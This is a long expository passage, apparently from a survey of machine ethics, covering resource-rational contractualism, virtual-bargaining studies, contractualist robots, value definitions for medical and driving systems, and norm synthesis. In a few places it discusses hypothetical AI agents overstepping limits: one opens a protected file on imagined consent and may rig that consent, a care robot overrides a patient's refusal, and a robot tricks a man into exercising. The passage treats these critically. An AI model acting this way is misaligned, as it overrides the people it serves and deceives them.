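*Resource-rational contractualism* (Levine, Chater and colleagues, 2024) builds a theory of moral psychology on this idea. It proposes that ideal moral judgements are the ones rational people would agree to if they could bargain over the matter. Bargaining over everything would take far too long, so people use shortcuts that usually give a similar answer. They are "resource-rational" in that they spend more effort only when a better answer is worth it.

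Levine and colleagues use the Nash bargaining solution to define precisely "what rational people would agree to". It picks the arrangement that gives the highest product when everyone's gains, compared with no deal, are multiplied together. Suppose two people must divide ten tokens, each worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second. Giving all ten to the second person produces the largest total, $20, but the first person gains nothing and so has no reason to agree. The product is highest when each person gets five tokens, worth $5 to the first and $10 to the second. The total falls to $15, but both people have a reason to accept.

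People can economise on bargaining in two ways. They can imagine a negotiation, or recall an old one, instead of holding it. They can also agree on something more general than the case in front of them, such as a rule. Combining the two gives nine methods, from the most expensive at the top left to the cheapest at the bottom right:

| What the agreement covers | Negotiate in person | Imagine the negotiation | Reuse an earlier agreement |
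|---|---|---|---|
| This one case | Friends split a taxi fare | Would my colleague mind if I took a granola bar from her desk? | The professor let me off for lateness last time |
| How much each person's welfare counts | A health agency sets priorities for scarce treatment | Would my friend feel that I value her enough? | Parents cut a cake so that each child's wishes count equally |
| A rule for many cases | A legislature debates a law | What if everybody did that? | Customers queue for coffee |

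On this view, adding up outcomes and following rules both approximate what people would agree to. Once people have settled how much each person's welfare counts, choosing the action with the highest weighted total usually comes close to what they would have negotiated. This takes less effort than negotiating, and following a rule takes even less because nobody has to predict consequences.

Levine and colleagues expect people to switch to methods that take more effort when a case is unusual, when the stakes are high, or when they suspect they would benefit from reopening the agreement. The third prediction is plausible for people. An employee who wants the best office, for example, may decide that the seniority rule needs review. But a designer would not want an AI system to copy this behavior.

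The top middle cell of the table is virtual bargaining, in which someone simulates a negotiation over a particular case. Doctors do something similar when they operate on an unconscious crash victim, presuming that the patient would consent. The care robot could reason the same way if it found the woman unconscious. It has much less justification for presuming her consent when she is awake and has just refused.

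### Do people bargain in their heads?

Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested virtual bargaining with a deliberately strange story. A rich stranger offers a man named Hank money to do something to his neighbour's property, such as painting the mailbox blue, pouring bleach on the lawn or demolishing the house. Each of 360 online workers read one of six versions. In five of them, the offer ranged from $100 to $1 million, and in the sixth, the stranger threatened the life of Hank's son. Each participant judged whether ten kinds of damage would be morally acceptable and said how much Hank would then owe the neighbour. Another 100 people estimated how much a stranger would have to pay Hank to do the same things to Hank's own property.

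In the cash versions, approval rose with the size of the offer (a regression coefficient of 0.136) and fell with the compensation that people would demand for the damage (−0.212), with both amounts on logarithmic scales. Neither the offer nor the damage should have affected the answers if people were applying a strict rule about property, and only the damage should have if they were applying a softer one.

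The same pattern would also appear if participants were adding up everyone's benefits, or if they assumed that Hank cares about his neighbour to some degree. The payments helped distinguish these two theories from virtual bargaining. Many participants gave the neighbour half of the money, as people often do in bargaining games. Others gave an amount that rose with the damage, or the whole offer when it was too small to cover the damage. Maximising total welfare between two equally wealthy neighbours would explain the even splits, and Hank's concern for his neighbour would explain the compensation, but neither theory explains both kinds of payment.

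A mixture of the two still could, so the second study used a different story. Hank picks a stranger called Steve from the phone book and can earn $1 million by painting Steve's house. He has also read about Carol, whose house someone painted by accident. Of the 163 participants who passed the attention checks, 42.3% thought Hank should accept and pay only Steve, 41.7% thought he should refuse, and nobody thought he should pay only Carol. If Hank simply cared about strangers whose houses had changed colour, he would have as much reason to pay Carol as Steve. 1.8% wanted him to give the money to charity, which would probably do the most good.

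These results are good evidence against simple welfare maximisation, but they leave other explanations open. W. D. Ross's duty to make amends, from the previous section, would also favour Steve over Carol. That duty would not explain why anyone should pay half a million dollars for a coat of paint, but a separate habit of splitting windfalls evenly might. Levine and colleagues acknowledge a similar possibility, in which Hank pays to prevent the owner's anger and participants like even splits for unrelated reasons.

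The third study tested whether people choose differently depending on how reasonable the neighbour is. Half the participants read that he was reasonable and would probably agree to the painting, while the other half read that he was unreasonable and would probably refuse even if it left him better off. The first attempt, with 145 usable participants, narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). In a repeat with 582, clearly more people chose to accept and share the money when the neighbour was reasonable.

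Participants did not simply replace the difficult neighbour with an ideally rational one, which matters for anyone who wants a machine to simulate consent. A care robot that consulted an imaginary "rational patient" might decide that she would want the tablet, and so overrule the real woman in favour of a version of her that the designers find easier to deal with.

In the first study, 59.7% of participants rejected every request they saw. Among the remaining 123 people, the offer and the damage still affected approval, but the coefficient for the offer was about half as large. Levine and colleagues suggest that some of those who refused may also have been bargaining, but with a neighbour they imagined would be furious. This makes the theory harder to refute, since it can then explain both people who break the rule and people who keep it. The researchers propose testing this by telling participants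 that the neighbour would happily take the money but is out of town. People who had imagined an angry neighbour should then change their minds, while those who follow the rule for its own sake should still refuse.

### A proposal for aligning AI

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, turn the psychological theory into advice for designers. They want an AI system to have several methods available, such as following a rule or simulating a bargain, and to choose the one with the highest expected value for the case at hand:

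value of a method = expected (gain to person 1 × gain to person 2 × …) − cost of using the method

The resources an agent uses include computing time and the effort of finding out what people want. In one of the paper's cases, an AI agent could open a protected file on a shared drive but cannot reach the research collaborator who owns it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance the owner would welcome this, in which case the user gains 6 and the owner gains 4. Following the rule against opening other people's files uses almost no resources and gains nobody anything, so it scores 0. Simulating the bargain uses 2 units of resources and, if the simulation is accurate, leads to a product of 6 × 4 = 24 half the time. Its score is 0.5 × 24 − 2 = 10, so the agent should simulate. If each person gained only 1, the score would be 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, and the agent should follow the rule.

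Subtracting the cost of computing makes the score depend on the units used to measure each person's gains. The Nash solution on its own does not, because doubling one person's numbers doubles the product for every option and leaves the ranking unchanged. The cost of computing does not double with them. In the low-stakes version of the file case, measuring the owner's gain in units a tenth of the size would turn 1 into 10 and the score into 5 − 2 = 3. The agent would now simulate the bargain, although nothing about the case has changed. A program must also first discard any option that leaves somebody worse off, because two people who each lose 3 have a product of +9.

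Levine and colleagues' experiment used prompts, rather than this formula, to steer four language models towards different ways of reasoning. They tested the models on 240 cases that an AI agent might face. In the 120 easy cases, breaking a common rule would slightly benefit only the rule-breaker. In the 120 hard cases, breaking it would benefit everyone involved. One prompt asked for a simple verdict, one asked the model to find and apply the relevant rules, and one asked it to simulate a negotiation. The fourth told the model to consider how unusual the case was and how much was at stake, then choose between rules and negotiation.

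All four prompts produced nearly perfect accuracy on the easy cases. On the hard ones, rule-based reasoning did badly and simulated bargaining stayed nearly perfect, but bargaining used the most text, which Levine and colleagues treated as the measure of effort. The prompt that let the model choose fell between the two on both accuracy and effort. It helped OpenAI's o4-mini, the smallest model tested, the most, so more capable models may benefit less from it. Even simply asking for a verdict did reasonably well, with very little text.

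The accuracy figures measure how closely a model follows contractualism. The researchers wrote the cases and decided the correct answers themselves, using the contractualist ideal. In these cases, one can find that ideal by simulating a bargain, so a model that simulates a bargain should score well. Its score gives no reason to prefer contractualism to a strict rule against opening other people's files.

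Letting an agent imagine the consent it needs is also risky. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues warn that people can rig a virtual bargain, for instance by deciding that the neighbour never liked his lawn and would welcome the bleach. The agent in the file case has a similar incentive, because opening the file would help it finish its task. One possible remedy, from the alignment proposal, is to have separate AI debaters represent the different parties and a committee of people accept or reject the bargain they reach. This would be too slow to do for every file, but the designers could train the system on the bargains the committee accepted.

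### Sweepy and the contract-based model

Vidal and colleagues' contract-based model starts from norms rather than simulated negotiations. An AI system identifies the norms that an action would break and estimates how much each affected person cares about them. It uses people's feedback to add new norms and adjust the importance of existing ones for different social groups and kinds of relationship. The system can then justify a choice to someone by pointing to the norms at stake and the people who care about them.

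Any model of this kind also needs a way to combine the estimates. Suppose a robot can vacuum now, while a grandmother is asleep, or wait and leave the floor dirty for three other residents. She rates the norm against disturbing people's rest at 9, and the others each rate the norm about clean floors at 4. If the robot adds up the ratings, it vacuums, because waiting breaks norms with a total rating of 12 and vacuuming breaks one rated 9. This puts the grandmother in the same position as the light sleeper. If the robot instead acts on the strongest individual complaint, it waits, because her 9 is higher than anyone else's 4. T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism favours the second method, because it considers each person's objection separately and does not let several small objections combine to outweigh a large one.

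*Modelling Moral Decision-Making in a Contractualist Artificial Agent* (Dalmasso, Marcos-Vidal and Pretus, 2025) applies a related model to a cleaning robot called Sweepy. The model treats an action as appropriate if the norms that govern interactions between a pair of agents can justify it. Norms can therefore differ between relationships, so a robot might have to keep quiet in the afternoon for a night-shift worker but not for her flatmate. Sweepy decides what to do by combining norms that its designers define in advance with feedback from its users.

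The evidence for Sweepy comes from simulations, in which it learned and adapted its actions across different scenarios. Dalmasso and colleagues take this as a sign that the model is robust and flexible. Simulations can show that a program responds to feedback as its designers intended, but researchers would have to ask the people affected by Sweepy's decisions whether they are justifiable, or at least compare the decisions with people's judgements of the same scenarios.

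Dalmasso and colleagues also argue that their approach supports autonomy and fairness better than utilitarian or deontological models. The argument is stronger for autonomy, since a robot that learns from its users lets them shape how it behaves. Fairness concerns everyone affected, and some of them may never give the robot any feedback. For example, a neighbour who lives below Sweepy's owner also hears the vacuum cleaner, but if only the owner can correct the robot, it may learn to satisfy the owner at the neighbour's expense, an outcome that contractualism should prevent.

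### Trust is not evidence of being right

The preprint *Does Contractualism Shape Trust and Perceived Agency in Social Robots?* compared how people see robots and humans that follow utilitarian, deontological or contractualist principles, measuring perceived reliability, moral trustworthiness, moral agency, complexity and intentionality. People saw contractualist agents as more reliable, more morally trustworthy and having more moral agency than utilitarian ones, and as more reliable than deontological ones. The researchers conclude that contractualism may be a better foundation for socially acceptable and trustworthy AI.

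The ratings support "acceptable" more than "trustworthy". Two robots could explain their decisions in the same considerate terms even if one had correctly worked out what the residents want and the other had guessed wrong. Someone who heard only the explanations would have no reason to trust one more than the other. A robot can even gain trust by deceiving people. In the previous section's example, Mr Smith might have completely trusted the elder-care robot that tricked him into exercising. *Should we Trust Social Robots?* (2025) treats what trust is, what trustworthiness is and when trust is warranted as three different questions, and the ratings don't resolve any of them.

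For a contractualist, a decision is right because the people affected could accept it, knowing the relevant facts. A participant who rates a robot's general character is usually not one of those people and may know very little about how it decides, so such ratings don't show that its decisions meet this standard. They are still useful for predicting whether people will use such a robot.

### Animals and future people

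In 2026, *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published commentaries on resource-rational contractualism, a theory proposed by Levine, Chater and colleagues. One objection was that nonhuman animals and people who have not been born cannot negotiate. In *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, Lloyd argues that Levine, Chater and colleagues understate how many ordinary moral judgements their theory cannot easily explain, including judgements about these two groups. Lloyd also thinks they exaggerate how much deontological and consequentialist theories leave unexplained.

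Levine and colleagues anticipate part of the objection in the original article, conceding that some moral commitments do not come from agreement. For example, infants have almost no bargaining power, and evolution better explains why parents care for them. They suggest that people stretch existing agreements to cover strangers they will never meet, much as a shopkeeper might treat a passing tourist as politely as a regular customer. People may also be kind to those who cannot repay them because kindness makes them look like good partners to those who can. Both explanations could extend to animals.

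They may satisfy a psychologist, who only has to explain why people care about dogs, but they are awkward for an engineer. If people care about the dog because they stretch an agreement too far, a robot that applied the theory more exactly than people do would give the dog less weight. The designer could appoint someone to bargain for the dog, but that person would need to know how much the dog's fear counts against a clean floor, which the bargain was meant to determine.

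### Unequal bargaining power

The Nash solution gives less to people who would have less without a deal. Suppose a worker and an employer can produce 100 together. Without a deal, the worker would have 10 and the employer, who can easily hire someone else, would have 60. The Nash solution maximizes the product of their gains, so the worker gets 25 and the employer gets 75. If both had the same fallback, they would get 50 each.

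Levine, Chater and colleagues accept that, under a straightforward version of their theory, there is nothing wrong with a desperate worker taking a terrible job, since both sides are better off than they would be without it. They note that many people find this unjust, although others think any arrangement is acceptable if everyone agrees to it. Their most promising reply is to have people bargain over rules for a whole society instead of individual deals. Each person will be the stronger party in some situations and the weaker party in others, so everyone has a reason to protect whoever is weaker. The philosopher John Rawls went further and imagined people choosing the rules behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they would occupy.

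The first half of this reply does not work on someone who expects to be strong in nearly every situation. The veil works on that person because it hides their advantages. But bargaining alone would not produce the veil, so somebody has to impose it as a condition of fairness before the bargaining starts.

Without the care robot, the woman might have to leave her home, so she might let its manufacturer film her all day in return for care. The alignment proposal excludes agreements that depend on deception, manipulation or coercion, but nobody has deceived or coerced her. A designer who thinks the deal is exploitative has to limit what the company may ask for, regardless of what the woman would agree to.

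### Describing morality or prescribing it

The two 2024 papers describe how people make moral judgements, so they cannot justify what the 2025 proposal recommends for AI systems. If they could, the 41.7% who wanted Hank to turn the stranger away would be evidence against the proposal. The proposal's separate argument for contractualism is that people with different values can endorse the same principles through a fair process, so no group has to impose its views on the rest. Someone could accept this without believing that anybody bargains in their head. Levine, Franklin and colleagues also invite researchers who prefer a different ideal to use the same method of approximating it with reasonable effort.

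The psychology is also useful to designers because people write rules expecting others to interpret them sensibly. In the alignment proposal's example, an "emergency vehicles only" sign might allow an ordinary car carrying medical staff to an emergency, but not an ambulance whose driver is visiting a friend. A machine that has to obey human rules needs to interpret them the same way, whichever moral theory is correct.

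Some critics also dispute the theory's description of how people make moral decisions. *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026) argues that people's methods may be less hierarchical than the theory suggests, and that computational capacity alone does not determine which one they use. Levine, Chater and colleagues, in *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism*, respond to the commentaries as a whole by revising the theory, and credit them with clarifying its limitations. The dispute over how people choose between methods matters less to an engineer, who can program the choice directly. But the engineer must still decide how to weigh computing time against the value of finding out what somebody would have agreed to, and the formula in the alignment proposal takes that trade-off as given.

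## Defining a value so that a program can compute it

In most of the systems so far, people supply the moral scores. For example, an ethicist told MedEthEx how far each option respected a patient's autonomy, and the program learned only how to rank the options. To compute such a score itself, a program needs a definition of autonomy in terms of things it can measure.

To compute a value such as justice, a program needs value semantics, the measurable conditions behind the label. Two people who use the same word may disagree about these conditions. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give the example of fairness, which can mean balanced give and take or an equal distribution of workload. Suppose two nurses share 12 night shifts a month, and one of them works 10 this month because the other worked 10 last month. Someone who values give and take would call this fair, but a program that compares the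 number of shifts each month would report it as unfair.

Some labels already have a widely used definition, but others, such as justice in a hospital, have no equally accepted formula. For income inequality, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues point to the Gini index, which is calculated from people's incomes and the size of the population.

Researchers have tried to define values by discussing them with experts, giving many people the same questionnaire about concrete cases, inferring what people value from their choices, or having a program look for values in what people write.

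### Asking three doctors

In 2023 and 2024, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues spent several months discussing the four principles of medical ethics with three doctors from Hospital del Mar in Barcelona. They first needed facts about patients that a formula could use, so they and the doctors chose 13 variables that weren't specific to one diagnosis or field of medicine. Some describe the patient's prospects, such as frailty and whether they are likely to live longer than 12 months. Others describe daily life, such as how much pain the patient is in, whether family or friends can help, and how well the patient can wash, eat or manage money. One records whether the patient has left instructions about treatment, though not what the instructions are.

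The team then followed the bioethicist Robert Veatch in dividing the principles into two groups. Beneficence and non-maleficence depend on an action's consequences, while autonomy and justice depend on whether the action is acceptable in itself. For the two principles that depend on consequences, the score has this form:

score = G(g₁(before, after) + g₂(before, after) + …)

Each g compares one variable before and after the treatment, and G converts the total of these comparisons into a score. In the simplest version, g subtracts the later number from the earlier one, and G leaves the total unchanged. The formula does not include the action, so an operation that a patient agreed to gets the same beneficence score as one forced on them, and only the autonomy score can differ.

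Suppose a treatment lowers a patient's pain from high to low but leaves them slightly less able to look after themselves. If pain runs from 0 (low) to 1 (high), the fall in pain adds 1 to the treatment's score. The hospital measures self-care with the Barthel index, which the team divides into five bands. On a scale that also runs from 0 to 1, losing one band should subtract 0.25, giving the treatment a score of 0.75.

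The subtraction works only if lower numbers are better, which is true of pain, but a higher Barthel score means that the patient can do more. Unless someone reverses that scale, the program will add 0.25 for the lost independence and report 1.25. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues note that designers have to choose and normalise each variable's range with this in mind. Normalising also sets moral priorities, because going from high pain to low pain now counts exactly as much as going from complete dependence to complete independence, and nobody asked the doctors whether they agree with that weighting.

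Variables that a treatment cannot change also add nothing to the score in the simple formula. The patient's age is the same before and after treatment, so the same pain relief scores the same at 25 and at 95. Many people would want that result, but anyone who thinks age or frailty should affect how much a benefit counts would need a more complicated g.

The formula also has to distinguish doing good from avoiding harm. If both principles use the same variables and subtraction, they always get the same score. But the doctors who recorded the catheter case in the first section judged that the procedure promoted beneficence and demoted non-maleficence. One solution would be to count only improvements towards beneficence and only setbacks towards non-maleficence. The treatment in the example would then score 1 for beneficence and −0.25 for non-maleficence.

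The discussions produced a general form and a list of candidate variables but left g and G open, although Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues describe the result as clear equations for these two principles. The researchers found that settling g and G by discussion took too long and would still have captured the views of only three people.

### Adding up autonomy

For autonomy, the discussions produced the three norms described in the first section: inform the patient, respect their wishes, and do not pressure them. These summarize longer lists in the bioethics literature. Respecting the patient's wishes, for instance, covers the rights to refuse treatment, to withdraw consent at any time, and to have their latest wishes followed after they can no longer express them.

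The medical team gets a mark of 1 for each norm it kept and 0 for each norm it broke. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues offer the weighted sum from the first section as only one way to combine these marks. Suppose a hospital gives informing the patient a weight of 0.3, respecting their wishes 0.5, and avoiding pressure 0.2. If doctors inform a patient and apply no pressure, but then treat the patient against their will, the weighted sum for autonomy is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. Taking the lowest of the three marks instead would give a score of 0.

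The lowest mark fits the idea that some acts are wrong whatever else the doctor does right, but it treats every breach alike. A doctor who forgets to mention a side effect gets the same 0 as one who operates on a patient who refused. A compromise is to make respect for the patient's wishes a condition for getting any score at all, and to divide the score between the other two norms in the same proportion as before (0.6 for information and 0.4 for avoiding pressure):

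| Norm broken | Weighted sum | Lowest mark | Wishes as a condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Inform the patient | 0.7 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Respect the patient's wishes | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Do not pressure the patient | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 |

All three methods use the same norms and marks, and no medical fact shows which is correct. A designer who picks one is deciding whether good communication can make up for ignoring a refusal. The weighted sum also gives 0.5 to a team that tells a patient nothing, pressures them into agreeing, and then does what they agreed to, so a hospital board that saw only the scores could not tell this case from the forced treatment.

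Even equal weights can favor one norm, depending on how the team divides up what it scores. Respect for the patient's wishes makes up a third of the score if the team counts it as one of three norms. It makes up half if the team instead lists the rights behind each norm, with two about information, three about wishes and one about pressure.

The discussions produced no norms for justice. Justice can mean equal access to care, freedom from discrimination, or holding institutions responsible for their decisions. It is the only one of the four principles that concerns people other than the patient, and none of the 13 variables describes those people. The doctors could still judge individual cases, and they recorded that the catheter demoted justice. People can evidently apply a value before they can define it, which is one reason to ask them about cases.

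### A questionnaire for doctors and nurses

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues therefore designed a questionnaire that any hospital could repeat. They start with 75 real patients. Five medical professionals review 15 each, pick out those for whom an action might promote one principle and demote another, and name the variables that matter. The researchers then vary these variables to create about 150 realistic but synthetic cases. They plan to recruit ten doctors and nurses from several departments, who will do two tasks:

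- **Predicting the outcome.** Each participant sees 15 cases, with a diagnosis and a proposed action, and predicts how the patient's variables will change.
- **Judging the principles.** Each participant sees 45 other cases, with the predicted changes but without the diagnosis, and says whether the action promoted, demoted or did not affect each principle.

Three people will judge each case, which gives 450 sets of judgements. The researchers leave out the diagnosis at this stage because they and the doctors believe it makes no difference to the principles once the other variables are known. The questionnaire cannot test this belief, since nobody sees the diagnosis when judging the principles. Showing the diagnosis to half the participants would help test it.

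A search program then looks for the formula that best predicts the answers. It builds candidates from the variables, whole numbers and the four operations of basic arithmetic, and rates each one like this:

rating = fit to the answers − λ × number of operations

The number λ sets how heavily the program penalizes long formulas. Short formulas are easier to explain and less likely to fit accidents in the data, but the penalty can also affect the formula's moral content. Multiplying the three marks for autonomy takes two operations, as does adding them with equal weights, and the product is 0 whenever the team breaks any norm. Adding them with weights of 3, 5 and 2 takes five operations, so with a large λ and only a few hundred answers, the program may choose a formula that treats the norms as equally important even if the doctors think otherwise.

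The researchers would need to fix other problems in the design before running the search. Their list of variables for a formula includes the participant's own answer, so the program would find a useless formula that predicts the answer perfectly by repeating it. The search also could not discover how much doctors care about a patient's wishes because, as the first section noted, no variable records whether anyone followed them.

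Combining the answers can also hide disagreement. Suppose one doctor says an action promoted autonomy (+1), another says it demoted autonomy (−1), and a third says it had no effect (0). A formula that minimises the average error will give 0, although two of the three doctors thought autonomy was affected. The researchers' method allows them to avoid this by fitting a separate formula for each person, but each formula would then depend on only 45 cases.

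The 2024 paper describes this plan but does not report any fitted formulas. The researchers would judge a formula by how closely it matches the participants' answers, so a good fit would show that the formula reflects the views of ten clinicians. A stronger test would be to leave some cases out of the search and use the formula to predict the answers to them. The researchers could also check how often the three people who judge the same case agree, since no formula can match all of them when they differ.

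Patients take no part in the discussions or the questionnaire, although two of the principles are about what is good for them and one is about their right to decide. The project's earlier paper lists two "patient values", control of symptoms and better quality of life, but Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues report that doctors supplied these too and acknowledge that they overlap with the four principles. In the catheter case, the doctors also recorded that the procedure promoted both patient values and demoted cost efficiency, which made four values promoted and three demoted. If both patient values are already part of beneficence, the count becomes two promoted and three demoted.

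### Inferring values from choices

People may find it easier to choose well than to explain their choices. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues (2026) use this in a two-step method. A program first learns what each value means from experts' comparisons, then learns how much each value matters to a particular person from that person's actions.

In the first step, experts look at two courses of action and state how much better one of them serves a single value, such as sustainability. The method expresses this as a number between 0 and 1, where 0.5 is a tie:

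strength of preference for A over B = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

In the route example from the first section, the motorway scores −1.2 on sustainability and the city route −2.0, so the preference for the motorway is 0.69. The program receives many such preferences, but not the scores, and trains a neural network to assign scores that would produce those preferences.

The program needs to know how much more sustainable one route is than another, not just which is more sustainable. Suppose the network scored the city route at −1.3 instead of −2.0. It would still rank the motorway as more sustainable, but for the driver who counts efficiency double, the city would total −4.9 and the motorway −5.4, so the program would choose the wrong route. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that training on exact strengths of preference prevents this error, because the learned scores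 then differ from the true ones only by a constant. The proof assumes that training fully succeeds, the network can represent the true scores, and a chain of comparisons connects all the options.

Real experts cannot report a preference of 0.69, so the researchers suggest having them rate each option and putting the ratings into the formula. The result then depends on the rating scale. A doctor who rates two treatments 5 and 4 out of 5 gets a preference of 0.73, but the equivalent ratings of 10 and 8 out of 10 give 0.88.

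The second step uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goals that would explain a person's behaviour. The program guesses a weight for each value and calculates how someone with those weights would act. It then compares how often the simulated person and the real one take each action in each situation, adjusts the weights to reduce the difference, and repeats.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested both steps in two simulations. In Firefighters, an agent responds to a fire in a tall building, and its values are professionalism and proximity. Professionalism means following good practice, such as containing a fire only with the right equipment. Proximity means saving as many lives as possible, even under hard conditions. Evacuating people from an intense fire serves proximity, but it may violate professionalism if the firefighter knows little about the state of the building.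 In Roadworld, drivers cross 714 road segments of Shanghai's network, and their values are sustainability (using less fuel), comfort (avoiding fast roads) and efficiency (saving time).

The first step worked well. When the researchers compared random pairs of trajectories under various weights, the learned scores gave the same preference as the simulator's own scores in more than 98% of cases in Firefighters and in all cases in Roadworld. But this step needed 10,000 comparisons per value in Firefighters and 7,000 in Roadworld, while the hospital questionnaire would collect only 450 judgements of each principle. In theory, a simple value needs far fewer comparisons if the researchers choose them well, but they would have to know in advance which features matter and that the features add up.

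In Firefighters, the second step recovered the weights almost exactly. It estimated 0.401 and 0.601 for an agent whose true weights were 0.4 for professionalism and 0.6 for proximity. Roadworld was harder because roads that save time also tend to save fuel. One simulated driver had weights of 0 for sustainability, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for efficiency, but the program estimated 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. The estimated weights still led to almost the same routes and agreed with the driver's true preferences on 95% of random pairs.

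This error hardly matters for a system that only chooses routes. But a value-aware system also has to explain its choices, and this one could tell the driver that it picked a road partly because they care about the environment. More observations of the same kind would not correct the error, because both sets of weights predict the same behaviour. The researchers would have to find roads that save fuel but take longer, or ask the driver.

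The tests compared the program's answers with scores and weights that the researchers had built into the simulations, so they show that the method can recover a known answer. They involved no human choices. For the second step, the researchers also gave the program each agent's complete decision rule, which in real life it would have to estimate from a limited number of trips. In related work, the group used a real dataset of one-off choices, but it has not yet used real data on sequences of decisions.

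Real drivers would also violate the method's assumption that people choose according to their values and consider anything else only to break a tie. A driver who avoids the motorway because of the toll would appear to value comfort, since comfort in Roadworld means avoiding fast roads. The method also assumes that everyone in a society understands each value in roughly the same way. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues consider this realistic for some medical values, such as autonomy and beneficence. The hospital researchers are less sure, and hope to repeat their questionnaire in other departments, hospitals and countries to find out how much the definitions vary.

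### Finding values in text

People also express values in what they write, and a classifier can search far more text than researchers can read. In *MoVa*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) assembled 16 datasets of tweets, news, arguments, moral scenarios and other texts, and developed a prompt for labeling them with a language model. The datasets use four theories, including moral foundations theory and Schwartz's ten basic values from the first section. The other two are morality-as-cooperation, which explains morality as solutions to problems of living together, such as sharing property, and common morality, which consists of ten rules against causing harm, such as "do not kill" and "do not deceive".

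The prompt covers every value in a theory at once. Earlier researchers had used a separate request for each value, and the change improved the results considerably. Chen and colleagues measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a classifier misses labels or adds false ones. On Reddit comments, the score rose from 0.21 to 0.43 for authority and from 0.14 to 0.38 for sanctity. Values often appear together in text, so identifying loyalty in a comment helps a model predict whether the comment is also about authority. When the researchers used separate requests again but included the other values the model had already found, most of the improvement remained.

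Adding definitions of the values to the prompt did not significantly improve the results for moral foundations. This is convenient for a researcher labeling a million tweets, but it is a problem for anyone who needs a program to follow a particular definition. The model apparently already associates "fairness" with certain kinds of text, which may not match what a hospital means by the word. Definitions did seem to help with morality-as-cooperation, where the prompt that included them did best on four of the seven values. Chen and colleagues suggest that this may be because the theory's concepts are more complex, or because the models had seen less data about them in training.

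A label also gives less information than an alignment score. The prompt mostly has the model identify which values a text is about, and a text can be about fairness while defending an unfair policy. One of the datasets does cover whether a scenario supports, opposes or is unrelated to each of Schwartz's values, and the best model on it, DeepSeek-V3, was right 64% of the time. Newer models have since overtaken DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini, the two that Chen and colleagues mainly used, so accuracy may have improved. But even an accurate topic label would not measure whether an action serves the value.

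Chen and colleagues checked the classifier against labels from experts and paid online workers, but these labels are a shaky standard. Annotators decided that the sentence "People should be free to choose their preferred relationships" was not about liberty, while the classifier labeled it as about liberty. In another example, someone promises to look after their grandfather's dog, discovers an allergy, and finds the dog a new home. The annotators judged that this broke the rule to do one's duty, and the classifier did not label it a violation. This is a difference over what duty requires rather than what happened in the story, so counting the classifier's answer as an error treats the annotators' moral opinion as a fact.

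The researchers also used the classifier to examine psychological questionnaires, in which each question is supposed to measure one value. The classifier linked 17 of the 40 questions in a questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory to more than one value. It also linked a question from a moral foundations questionnaire to both authority and fairness. That question asks whether fair treatment should be the main principle when governments make laws, so someone who distrusts governments might seem to care less about fairness than they do. Because the classifier is imperfect, these results give psychologists a reason to review the questions but don't prove that the questions are faulty.

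VALAWAI has used text classifiers to study public debate in Italy. Prevedello, Gravino and colleagues (2025), in *VALAWAI*, describe a collection of tweets by Italian news sources and political organisations, along with the retweets and quotes they attracted. It covers 2018 to 2022 and the accounts behind about 95% of online engagement. The team trained a neural network on tweets that people had already labelled with moral foundations, then used it to label the rest. The researchers call the network very accurate, though they give no figure, and say it is limited to the topics in its training data. This limit matters a great deal in politics, where the topics keep changing and a network trained to recognise loyalty in one debate may miss it in the next.

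Their alternative analyses the meaning of a sentence by looking for frames, which are typical situations such as one person harming another. It works better on new topics and rarely finds a value that is not there, but it covers only a few values and misses many instances of them. Many of its labels can still be wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 out of 1,000 posts are about fairness, and that the method finds 30 of them and wrongly labels 18 others. More than a third of its 48 fairness labels would be wrong, even though it was right about 98% of the posts that are not about fairness.

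These errors matter less in an average over thousands of posts than in a judgement about one person. Chen and colleagues warn against using the output for a single text without further checks. The Italian project's next step is a browser plug-in that would show users how well a post matches their own moral values. The plug-in would have to judge each post and each user individually.

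## Calculating how well a set of rules serves a value

Once a program can score how well a state of the world serves a value, it can also score a set of rules by simulating what happens under them and scoring the result. For example, if a tax is meant to serve equality, the program can score the resulting incomes with the Gini index, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same income, towards 1, when one person has everything. The program calculates the index by adding up the income gaps between all pairs of people, counting each pair twice, and dividing the total by 2 × (number of people)² × average income. If four people earn 10, 20, 30 and 40, the gaps add up to 200 and the divisor is 2 × 4² × 25 = 800, so the Gini index is 0.25.

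A 20% tax collects 20 from these four people. If the government shares it out equally, everyone gets 5 back, and they end up with 13, 21, 29 and 37. The Gini index falls to 0.20, so by this measure the tax serves equality.

*Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2022) uses the same idea to find good rules automatically, which researchers call norm synthesis.

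### Searching for the best rules

The designer first lists the variables that describe a society, such as each person's wealth, and writes norms with adjustable numbers, such as a tax rate. The designer also defines each value as a function f that gives any state of the society a score from −1 (strongly opposes the value) to +1 (strongly promotes it). A program then simulates the society many times under a set of norms and calculates its alignment score:

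alignment of norms N with value v = average of f_v(final state) over the simulated runs under N

For equality, f is 1 − 2 × Gini index. The four people start with a score of 0.5, and the tax raises it to 0.6. The last step is to search for the numbers that give the highest score.

Because the score depends only on the final state, a society that goes through a famine and recovers scores the same as one that never had a famine. Montes and Sierra note that a designer could instead average the scores of every state along the way, or use the lowest.

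Their method builds on Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021), in *Value alignment*, who score each step from one state to the next:

alignment = sum of the changes in preference over all steps ÷ number of steps

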